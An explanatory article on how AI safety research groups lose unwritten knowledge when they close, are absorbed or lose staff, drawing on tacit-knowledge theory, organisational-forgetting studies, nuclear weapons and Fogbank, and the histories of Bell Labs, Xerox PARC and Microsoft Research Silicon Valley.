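# Loss of institutional knowledge when AI safety teams dissolve or institutes close

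## What a research group knows that is not on paper, and how groups end

An organisation loses institutional knowledge when it can no longer do, explain or find something that it once could, usually because the people who knew have left or the work has stopped. This has become a practical problem in AI safety since 2020, as several of the best-known research groups have closed, lost staff or given up the work they were known for. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the branch that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Much of this research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest happens in universities and small non-profits.

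A 2008 survey illustrates what can go missing when a research group closes. In July of that year the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the results in the five-page *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median respondent put the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 5%, and the chance of extinction from any cause at 19%. The 5% figure still appears in collections of AI risk estimates, but the text doesn't give the number of respondents or a breakdown of their professions. Readers can estimate the number from an appendix that plots each answer as a grey dot. However, Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, while noting that some might have meant "zero". If many did, the true median is lower. Only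 someone who handled the forms or talked to the participants could say how many people skipped the AI question, and whether they thought the risk negligible or had no opinion. A researcher can still try writing to Sandberg and Bostrom, but not to FHI, which closed in April 2024.

### What cannot be written and what merely was not

Sandberg and Bostrom could have fixed that gap with one more paragraph, but other knowledge cannot be written down. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His examples were riding a bicycle and swimming, which a person can do without being able to say how. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of attention. A cyclist attends to the road by relying on many small sensations of balance. The cyclist knows those sensations only by relying on them, and Polanyi argued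 that turning full attention to any one of them destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole. An experienced safety researcher who reads a model's answers and senses that the test is faulty may be similarly unable to say how they know.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins thought that "tacit" had come to cover too much. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds:

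- *Relational* knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- *Somatic* knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle.
- *Collective* knowledge comes from living in a community that shares standards. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the judgement of which loaf is acceptable rests with the people who eat bread.

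Collins holds that people can in principle put relational and somatic tacit knowledge into words, but sees no foreseeable way to do so for collective tacit knowledge.

Tacit knowledge, in the narrow sense, appears in skilled practice, and its holder cannot fully put it into words. Unwritten knowledge is broader and includes everything a group knows but has not recorded, even what a member could type up in an afternoon. Collins's relational knowledge, such as the survey's missing count, is unwritten but not tacit in the narrow sense. Outsiders cannot see the difference because, as Collins points out, a newcomer can get unrecorded relational knowledge only by dealing with the person who has it, just as with the deeper kinds. Collins's first study, of scientists learning to build a new type of laser, turned out on later reflection to be largely about relational knowledge. This is mildly encouraging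 for a group about to close, since it suggests that a good part of what looks like craft could be written down.

A case in physics shows how hard unwritten knowledge can be to pass on. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. The measure is the quality factor, Q, which is higher the longer the crystal rings. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, and none got above about 50 million.

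In the summer of 1998, Glasgow researchers spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team continued alone for three weeks with a crystal the visitor had left behind, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and reached 20 million. The visitor then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was poorer than he had said. The two groups did not measure more than 100 million in Glasgow until June 1999, after another week of working side by side. The Russian tricks included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, but Collins wrote that the exact method was too subtle to describe. After the Glasgow team had learned the skill, one of its members repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian in the room.

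AI safety research involves little handiwork, so somatic tacit knowledge probably matters less there than in a physics laboratory. "Mismatched salience", another item on Collins's 2001 list, applies almost unchanged. An experiment has so many variables that the experimenter does not realise which ones a newcomer needs to hear about, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. The same problem arises when people try to rerun another team's training code. Collins proposes that authors state how long an experiment took to work the first time, how many trials it took, and how hard it still is. This would take little effort, and although it would not transfer the skill, readers would know how much the paper leaves out.

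### Five places where the knowledge sits

Unwritten knowledge is most obviously held by individual people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that pioneered alignment research, has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. In the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had failed for justifiable reasons. An employee named the research push of 2020 and 2021, called it "absolutely the right bet", and said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The answer had no technical content. The next group with a similar idea would most want to know what the team tried and at which step it failed, and would have to find the people who took part to learn this.

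A group's knowledge also depends on its members' working relationships. Psychologists call one part of this transactive memory. Each member remembers some things and knows which colleagues to ask about the rest. The group can then draw on far more than any one member knows, but only while its members can reach each other. At FHI, people often asked each other in unplanned conversations. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls often failing to reach the office in the morning because colleagues had started a research conversation on the way, and describes the seminar-room whiteboards as the institute's "shared brains".

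Such relationships can also extend to people at other organisations. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, was responsible for talking to METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, by the researchers' own account, removed sensitive details before sharing material. A successor can take over the files on the first day, but presumably needs longer to learn whom to call at the other organisation and what that person will treat with discretion.

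Documents are the easiest of the five to copy, but they are less safe than they look. The surviving website of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has a page, *Archived Papers*, of technical reports that were too brief or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. One of them is Stuart Armstrong's "Utility indifference" of 2010, an early attempt to design an AI system that is indifferent to whether a particular event happens and so has no reason to prevent it. Without the archive, such papers would survive only in private copies. An archive also needs someone who can maintain it, and FHI's staff lost the ability to update their website in 2022, two years before the institute closed. Documents can also be withheld. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced research that was "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported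 that most results would stay inside the institute unless it expressly decided to release them.

Tools and data are a fourth store of a group's knowledge. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI published experiments on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising machines smarter than themselves. The released code, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, comes with a notice that it is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings, though in the developers' experience it gives qualitatively similar results under certain conditions. Anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's numbers has to work out how the settings differ or ask someone who worked on it. Still, the release preserved enough for others to build on. The research group EleutherAI tried variations on the method, including one in which a second copy of the strong model learns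 from the first copy's labels, and found no consistent gain from it. Work on the method continued after the OpenAI team ended, and in 2026 Anthropic used it as the baseline for nine automated researchers working in parallel.

The fifth place is the working group itself, as a template that others can observe and question when they try to copy what it does. FHI received delegations of civil servants who wanted to set up high-performing research institutions in their own countries. When Cambridge started its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director. A written description is a weak substitute for a working group. Sandberg lists FHI's habits, among them short renewable contracts and very few planning meetings, but quotes a member who doubts that the list would help a manager much without the right people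 and intellectual culture. The same member grants that FHI served as an "existence proof". Such proof can help people persist. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would keep trying without knowing that it can work.

### Four ways a group ends

Groups that end in different ways leave different things in place, so different things are at risk first. The order of risk given here for each ending is inferred from what remains, and nobody has measured it across AI safety groups.

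Closure means that the organisation ceases to exist. The template is lost first, because nobody can sit in on a seminar or ask how the group chooses its problems any more. Former members take their own knowledge to other organisations, which is called dispersal, and publishers keep the published papers. Unpublished documents are at risk next, because nobody is responsible for looking after them.

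In an absorption, the organisation assigns a dissolved team's staff and tasks to its other teams. The people, files and code all stay, so management can say with some justification that nothing has gone. Working relationships suffer first, because former teammates now have different managers and priorities, and fewer occasions to ask each other questions. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes such a merger, which coincided with the departure of the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an absorption has happened. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

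When many members of a team leave, the organisation remains and often keeps the team's name, but it loses what those people knew. The documents and tools stay, with fewer people able to use them. What the leavers can preserve depends largely on whether they go together. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford as a unit in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, so its members could keep working together. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes researchers resigning one at a time from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Researchers who leave this way take only what they know individually.

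In a change of course, the organisation stops a line of research but continues to exist. Tools and data decay first, because nobody runs the code any more or notices when it breaks. The researchers may still work there, and for a few years they can explain why the work stopped, if anyone asks. Outsiders tend to see the decision but not the reasons. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on the state of the research, argued that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that type was doomed.

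A group's end often combines several types, so the table gives the main type for each event. For example, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute had lost lead researchers and most of a promising junior cohort well before it closed.

| Date | Event | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | MIRI announces that the research programme it began in 2017 has largely failed | Change of course |
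| 2020–2021 | A group of OpenAI staff leaves and founds Anthropic | Mass departure |
| 2021 | FHI's AI governance team leaves Oxford and becomes independent | Mass departure |
| 2023 | MIRI shifts much of its focus to public communication | Change of course |
| April 2024 | FHI closes | Closure |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | Absorption, with departures |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team | Absorption |
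| February 2026 | Safety researchers resign from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barrett) | Individual departures |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merges safety into research as its head of safety leaves (Stan) | Absorption |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbands its Preparedness team; the company disputes this (Constantin) | Absorption, disputed |
| October 2026 | OpenAI fires three safety researchers (Chan) | Individual departures |

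## How unwritten knowledge is lost when work stops or teams break up

Organisational forgetting is the decline in a group's ability to do something through disuse, staff turnover or lost records. An organisation that changes course can lose a skill even if every researcher stays, because nobody practises it any more. When a group closes, its members can also lose what they were able to do together, though they all continue the same work elsewhere. Nobody has measured organisational forgetting in an AI safety group. The best evidence comes from shipyards, aircraft plants, physics laboratories, weapons programmes and patent records.

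### Disuse

Economists have long known that the hours needed to build a ship or an aircraft fall as the producer builds more of them. The original form of this learning curve counts every unit ever made as equally useful experience. A later version lets old experience fade:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

K is the stock of experience at the start of a month, q is the new work done during that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of that stock the organisation keeps into the next month. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and K is its total past output. If λ is below 1, a ship finished last month counts for more than one finished two years ago.

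Suppose a team does no new work and retains 95% of its stock of experience each month. It would have 54% left after one year and 29% after two. Its productivity would fall more slowly than its experience. On the standard learning curve, hours per unit fall by a fixed percentage each time experience doubles. If that percentage is 20, a common figure in manufacturing, the team would need about 22% more hours per unit after one idle year and 49% more after two.

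The model also applies to a group that shrinks but keeps working. At a steady workload, the stock settles at q/(1−λ), which is 20 months' worth of work when λ is 0.95. If the group then halves its workload, the stock gradually falls by half.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) made the best-known estimate of λ in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*. They used records from the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Several yards built almost the same ship repeatedly, so hours per ship can be compared between yards and over time. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quotes their result as a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, a yard that stopped work would have about 3% of its stock of knowledge left a year later. Argote and colleagues also found that yards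 that opened later started out more productive, so some experience did pass to new yards, but the yards do not seem to have learned from each other once open.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250. The labor hours needed per aircraft fell at first, as the learning curve predicts, then rose after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. An ordinary learning curve cannot produce that rise, because it assumes that experience only accumulates. Benkard's model reproduced it by assuming that about 4% of the stock of experience is lost each month, which leaves 61% of the original stock after a year.

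Other economists have disputed both results. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives data on the yards' equipment and the quality of their ships. The estimated rate of learning changed when the model included equipment, and part of the productivity gain had come at the expense of quality. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the rate of forgetting was much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% the same loss would take almost two years, and Thompson's summary allows for no loss at all.

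Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) challenged Benkard's aircraft study in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. Two of them had been economists in the 1980s at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, and knew what happened on its MD-80 assembly line when output changed. Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they first looked at strikes, which keep workers away from the line while supervisors do their jobs. At both companies, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched MD-80 costs without including any organisational forgetting. For the L-1011 they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute, so their case is weaker there, and they concluded only that forgetting played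 a much smaller role than Benkard had found.

| Estimate | Share retained each month | Left after one idle year | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, shipyards | 75–85% | 3–14% | 0.1–2% |
| Thompson, shipyards, as quoted by Hidalgo | 94–97% | 48–69% | 23–48% |
| Thompson, shipyards, lowest estimate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | about 96% | 61% | 38% |
| Illustration above | 95% | 54% | 29% |

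The early shipyard figure now looks far too high. The remaining estimates range from no loss to a loss of roughly half in a year, and even that range may not apply to research. Shipyards make the same product repeatedly, so forgetting can show up in the hours each ship takes. Nobody has a comparable measure for research groups, which try not to make the same product twice.

The closest evidence from office work suggests less forgetting. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* applied learning curves to seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no depreciation. This may be because drawings and calculations record more of an engineer's experience than shipyard paperwork does of a welder's. But the study covered only one firm, which was still in business, so it is weak evidence about a programme that has stopped altogether.

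The model also treats experience as a single quantity that declines steadily. That seems reasonable for speed on an assembly line, but less so for knowledge of why a team gave up on an approach, which one researcher may remember perfectly for ten years and then take to another job. The model does not distinguish forgetting from obsolescence either. Some of what a safety team knew about the language models of 2022 would be of little use in 2026 even if the team remembered all of it.

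Individuals do forget. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of people who returned to a task after a break, found that how much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. The strike evidence suggests that an organisation can keep much of its knowledge despite this forgetting, as long as somebody who understands the whole process keeps working. If so, an organisation that stops most work on a line of research but keeps one or two people on it part-time should lose much less knowledge through disuse than one that stops completely.

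### Nobody left to show how it is done

Staff turnover may cause more forgetting than disuse. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) separated the two in data on ambulance companies and their workforces, and found that turnover had twice the effect of individual skill decay. Ambulance crews can learn from colleagues who remain, but the loss is worse when everyone who could demonstrate a technique has gone. Three cases from physics and weapons work show how far documents can make up for that.

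Before he followed the sapphire measurements, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Physicists tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the electric current tends to collapse into a single arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The TEA laser avoids this by sending very short pulses across the tube rather than along it. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968, but the design stayed classified until 1970.

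The laser suited Collins's study because it was easy to tell whether one worked. It was also small and cost only £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and other equipment that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when those included unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who knew the design but had never built one was not enough.

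The documents left out several details, including the length of one wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse. A physicist working from the circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show lengths, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a complicated metal frame, and would have built the same frame, perhaps without knowing why.

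A single sentence could have fixed that problem once someone had noticed it. Collins later listed this kind of problem in the sapphire study as mismatched salience. A visit avoids this problem because the visitor can copy things that the hosts would never think to mention. When former members of a closed group are asked about their methods, they can only report what they noticed.

Nuclear weapons are a much larger test of the same idea. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium to be hard and designing the bomb to be easy. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task was too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of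 them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on the recollections of their designers. Designing the weapons took judgement that equations and computer programs did not capture. A simulation simplifies what happens in an explosion, so a designer has to decide how far to trust it for an untested device. Designers learned this by working alongside older designers and comparing predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

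Other countries' bomb programs give some support to this. Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still took four years from the start of their full-scale effort to their first test in 1949, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. Britain took more than five years after deciding to build a bomb, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But much of that time went into producing plutonium, so the dates don't show how much of the delay came from missing design skill. Designers' recollections are also imperfect evidence, because designers have good reason to stress how hard they would be to replace. And unlike the first team, anyone starting again would already know that a bomb can work.

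The United States had trouble remaking a material for its nuclear weapons after losing almost all the people who knew how. The classified material, code-named Fogbank, is used in several American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. A 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added about $69 million to the programme's cost and delayed it by at least a year.

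Missing records were only part of the problem. Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the old process as well as they could, but the material they produced did not match the original. According to an account Los Alamos published in 2009, the original material depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials used in the 1980s. Modern purification removed that impurity. The original workers had not known it mattered, so even perfect notes and interviews with all of them would have left it out. The engineers found the cause by chemically comparing old and new production, which required surviving information about the old materials as well as the old instructions.

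Rebuilding the laser took a visit or two, while rebuilding Fogbank took years of experiment. Much of the difference probably depends on whether anyone still had a working example. AI research has an advantage because a team can keep an exact copy of its code, data and trained models at little cost, and a successor can run them to find out what is missing from the notes. This helps only if someone keeps the copy and the successor is allowed to use it.

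### Broken collaborations

Breaking up a team can make its members less productive even when everyone who knows a technique is still alive, employed and willing to explain it. People who work together for years learn how to divide a problem, whose hunches to trust and which objections to expect. Economists use the term team-specific capital for the part of people's productivity that exists only while they work with particular colleagues.

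The loss from a team's breakup is hard to measure because collaborations usually end for a reason. If two researchers part after a project fails, their later results may be poor because of the failure rather than the parting. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying collaborations that ended when an inventor died. They linked American patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and identified about 4,700 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a similar inventor who had not died and compared what happened to the co-inventors of both.

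Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The gap opened gradually and did not close. Colleagues at the same firm who had never invented anything with the deceased showed little effect, which suggests that the loss did not come from general disruption to the employer. It was concentrated among close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues attribute most of it to experience that partners build up over time, rather than to a lucky match at the start. An employer that hires an equally able replacement would therefore still have to wait for the new partners to build up that experience.

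The effects of a breakup appear slowly, which makes a recent one hard to judge. Papers and patents already under way still come out on schedule, and work that never began leaves no record. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, so a count of its former members' publications two and a half years later would probably show only the early part of any such effect.

*Filling the Gap*, a later study in *Management Science*, examined the same question in corporate research, with more encouraging results. It used German employment records to follow the collaborators of 845 active inventors who died unexpectedly. On average the collaborators became moderately less productive, but those who worked for the same employer as the deceased showed no decline, and they were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. The proposed explanation is that an employer that wants to finish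 a project needs the remaining collaborators more than before, which gives them the bargaining power to get better pay or conditions for carrying on.

This may not hold for absorption, even though the remaining staff stay with the same employer, because the explanation depends on the employer wanting the project to continue. A company that breaks up a safety team on purpose may no longer want the project, in which case it has no gap to fill. Whether the former members keep their resources probably matters more than whether they keep their jobs.

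Reassignment can also do damage when the employer plans to resume the work. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of the Olympic Games, reviews earlier research which found that projects with long gaps between them struggle to keep a team together, because its members have less practice working with each other and move to other tasks in between. A company that assigned its safety researchers to product teams for a year and planned to reunite them later would face the same difficulty.

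A team that breaks up can quickly lose its team-specific capital. Eight people form 28 pairs of colleagues. If four stay together and the other four leave for four separate employers, only the six pairs among those who stayed remain, and the other 22 are lost. A count of researchers would show no loss, because all eight still work in the field. If the four who left had joined the same employer, they would have kept another six pairs, for a total of 12. This is one reason it mattered that FHI's governance researchers left Oxford as a unit.

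Counting pairs exaggerates the damage in some teams and understates it in others. Most teams of eight rely heavily on a few partnerships, and the findings on close-knit teams suggest that these partnerships provide most of the value. A team might lose little in a split that kept its two or three closest pairs together, but a great deal if one person whom everybody consulted left.

The studies of deaths are also an imperfect guide to breakups because death ends a collaboration completely, whereas former colleagues can still phone each other, read each other's drafts and sometimes write another paper together. But a death usually removes one partner and leaves the rest of the team in place, while a dissolution can separate all of them in the same week. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent those who then work for competing AI companies from discussing the questions they used to ask each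 other.

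## Where knowledge went when industrial research labs closed

Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, found that other companies used a hard disk drive maker's inventions less often after it left the industry. When a company leaves, its patents stay public and its engineers mostly find other jobs nearby, so the drop suggests that patents and engineers don't hold all the knowledge that matters.

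They followed 5,179 patents belonging to 57 firms, 40 of which stopped making disk drives between 1977 and 1997. They left out firms that a competitor had bought. To measure the flow of knowledge, they counted how many times other firms' new patents cited each old one every year. American law requires applicants to list every earlier invention they know of that bears on their own, and the patent examiner can add any that the applicant missed or hid. Citations are therefore a rough record of who builds on whose work.

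While the firms that left were still in business, other firms cited their patents about as often as survivors' patents, which suggests that worse technology does not explain the later drop in citations. After they left, their patents received 18% to 40% fewer citations than survivors' patents of the same age. The gap lasted until the patents were about 11 years old and then faded. The better estimate of the effect of the exit itself is an average loss of 0.05 citations a year, or 9%, from a statistical model that allowed for other differences between firms and patents.

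Hoetker and Agarwal explain the fall by the loss of the inventing firm as a template. Rivals who want to build on an invention can read the patent, but they also watch which follow-up work the inventing firm pursues, what it drops, and what it ends up selling. They can't do that once the firm is gone. If this explanation is right, the loss should be greatest for inventions that depended most on the firm's own habits. The loss was greater for patents from older firms, for patents that drew mainly on the firm's own earlier work, and for patents with many inventors.

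Each additional inventor on a patent was associated with 3.4% more citations while the firm was active, but 1.6% fewer after it left. If individuals carried all the knowledge, patents by larger teams should have held up best, because those teams put more people who understand the invention on the job market.

Citations could also fall without any loss of knowledge. Other firms might take an exit as a sign that the technology was a dead end, or stop citing a firm that could no longer sue them. Hoetker and Agarwal could not rule out either explanation for the overall fall. But both should affect all of a firm's patents about equally, so neither would explain why patents with many inventors lost more citations. Citations also fell for companies that stopped making disk drives but still sold other products, and those companies could still sue.

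A patent contains only what a firm chose to publish. The 9% therefore measures how much harder published knowledge is to use without the firm that produced it. Hoetker and Agarwal suspected that unpublished knowledge is affected more, but could not test this. Firms do not patent failed approaches, and a rival that tried to copy something and gave up leaves no citation. There is also wide variation around the average. Prairietek made disk drives for only five years, yet patents cited one of its inventions 106 times in the eight years after it closed.

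### What founders take with them

Some engineers who leave a company start their own. In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (2004), Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues studied 40 such firms in the disk drive industry, which they called spin-outs. Each had at least one founder who had worked for an existing drive maker the year before. On average, a spin-out had about 2.5 such founders. All had been senior employees, and nearly three-quarters came from research or production.

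Agarwal and colleagues measured technical skill by how close a firm's drives came to the highest storage density on the market for their size. Spin-outs tended to be more skilled over their lifetimes if their parents were more skilled when the founders left. The link was modest. If a parent was 10 percentage points closer to the highest density, its spin-out was predicted to be 1.5 points closer. The pattern was clearer for bringing new sizes of drive to market early. A third of the spin-outs whose parents had done this also did it, compared with 6.8% of other spin-outs. Spin-outs were also more likely to survive than any other type of new entrant, including ventures backed by existing disk drive makers.

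Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders transfer more knowledge than hired engineers do because they decide how the whole new firm works. But people who expect to succeed are more likely to leave and start a company, which may explain some of the advantage. The parent firms were generally still in business, so this is better evidence about departures than about closures.

Firms that were good at technology or quick to enter new markets, but not both, produced the most spin-outs. Employees seem most likely to take knowledge elsewhere when their company will not use it. Seagate and Miniscribe, for example, had developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it, and some of their frustrated employees left and founded Conner Peripherals.

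### Bell Labs

Bell Labs lost its people gradually, as its owner broke up and changed hands. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, set up the laboratory in 1925, and researchers there invented the transistor and the Unix operating system. Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the American R&D lab* counts 14 staff who later won Nobel Prizes and five who won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing.

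In 1984 an antitrust settlement made AT&T give up its local telephone companies, and some researchers moved from Bell Labs to Bellcore, a new laboratory that those companies shared. AT&T split again in 1996. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, an equipment maker, while AT&T kept some researchers in its own laboratory. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Alcatel-Lucent gave up basic physics research in 2008. Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016 and kept the Bell Labs name.

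The 1996 split interrupted work on convolutional networks, a type of neural network that recognises images. Yann LeCun and colleagues had developed them at Bell Labs, and banks had begun using them to read cheques. By LeCun's account, the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers went to Lucent, and the product group went to NCR, which made machines for banks. NCR also got the patents, though nobody there knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun switched to image compression and returned to the networks only after leaving AT&T in 2002. About ten years later, they became the standard way to recognise images.

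Everyone involved was still working, and the main results had been published. But after the split, the people who understood the method no longer worked with those who built the product, and no longer had the right to use the method. The split may not have caused all of the delay, because neural networks were going out of fashion anyway.

Unix fared much better. AT&T had licensed the source code to universities since the 1970s, so thousands of people outside Bell Labs could run it and change it. Two of the laboratory's best-known programmers, Rob Pike and Ken Thompson, later worked together at Google, where they designed the programming language Go with Robert Griesemer. They continued to use their old tools there, and Go's first compiler was based on one written for Plan 9, the system that Bell Labs had intended as a successor to Unix. After several changes of owner, Nokia transferred Plan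 9 to a non-profit foundation in 2021.

Former researchers disagree about whether anyone could build such a lab again. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Labs, doubted in the 1990s that companies had much reason to. Singer and Malkhi (2017), in *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs*, summarise him as arguing for directed, short-term research that brings steady improvements. If he was right, such labs needed a rare kind of owner, with a monopoly's income and patience, and former staff could not take those with them. Omer Reingold, a computer scientist who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, took the opposite view in Windows on Theory's *Out the Window* (2014). Reingold recalled that people mourned the end of academic-style research in industry after heavy layoffs there, but wrote that they were wrong because companies still needed it. Reingold later found it again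 at Microsoft.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox PARC, by contrast, stayed open while many of its ideas and people left. Xerox, the photocopier company, founded it in Palo Alto in 1970 to prepare for a future of digital documents. Its researchers built the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical display, as well as the laser printer and Ethernet, which connects computers in a local network. Douglas Engelbart and Bill English built the first mouse in the 1960s at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, now SRI, though Singer and Malkhi credit it to PARC. English later brought the idea to PARC when he moved there.

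Several researchers left to turn PARC's inventions into products. Robert Metcalfe founded 3Com to sell Ethernet equipment. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on PARC's word processor, joined Microsoft and led the development of Word. John Warnock and Charles Geschke had designed a language for describing printed pages. Frustrated by Xerox's reluctance to release it, they founded Adobe in 1982 and wrote a new one, PostScript. Agarwal and colleagues found much the same pattern in the disk drive industry. Xerox still made a great deal of money from laser printers.

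PARC was also a working example that outsiders could visit, and such an example can apparently help even a visitor who misunderstands it. In 1979 its researchers showed the Alto's software to a group from Apple. Bill Atkinson, an Apple programmer, left wrongly convinced that the Alto could keep redrawing a window partly hidden behind another. Believing that someone had already done it, he worked out how to do it himself.

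The largest group to leave together followed Bob Taylor, who had run PARC's computer science laboratory. Singer and Malkhi report that about a dozen researchers left in solidarity and joined him at the Systems Research Center (SRC), which he founded in 1984 for the computer maker DEC. Xerox kept the building, equipment and files, but DEC gained researchers who already knew how to work together and a manager who knew how to run such a laboratory.

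In 2023 Xerox donated PARC to SRI, the institute where Engelbart and English had built the mouse, but kept most of the patents. The remaining researchers therefore no longer work for the company that owns the rights to much of their past work. PARC's early software is better preserved. The Computer History Museum published the source code for PARC's Alto computer in 2014, and volunteers have since restored an original machine to working order. Alan Kay, who led one of PARC's best-known research groups, has long argued that the hard part of reproducing PARC is finding a funder who backs people instead of projects.

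### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley

Microsoft gave researchers at its Silicon Valley laboratory almost no time to prepare for the closure. Roy Levin and Mike Schroeder, who had both worked for Taylor at PARC and SRC, had founded the lab in 2001. Microsoft laid off most of the lab's researchers at a hastily called meeting on the morning of 18 September 2014. CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR's Letter to the Academic Community* (2014) gives the following day as the closing date. Reingold recalls that cardboard boxes were already waiting when the researchers got back to their offices, and they had until the end of the weekend to clear out.

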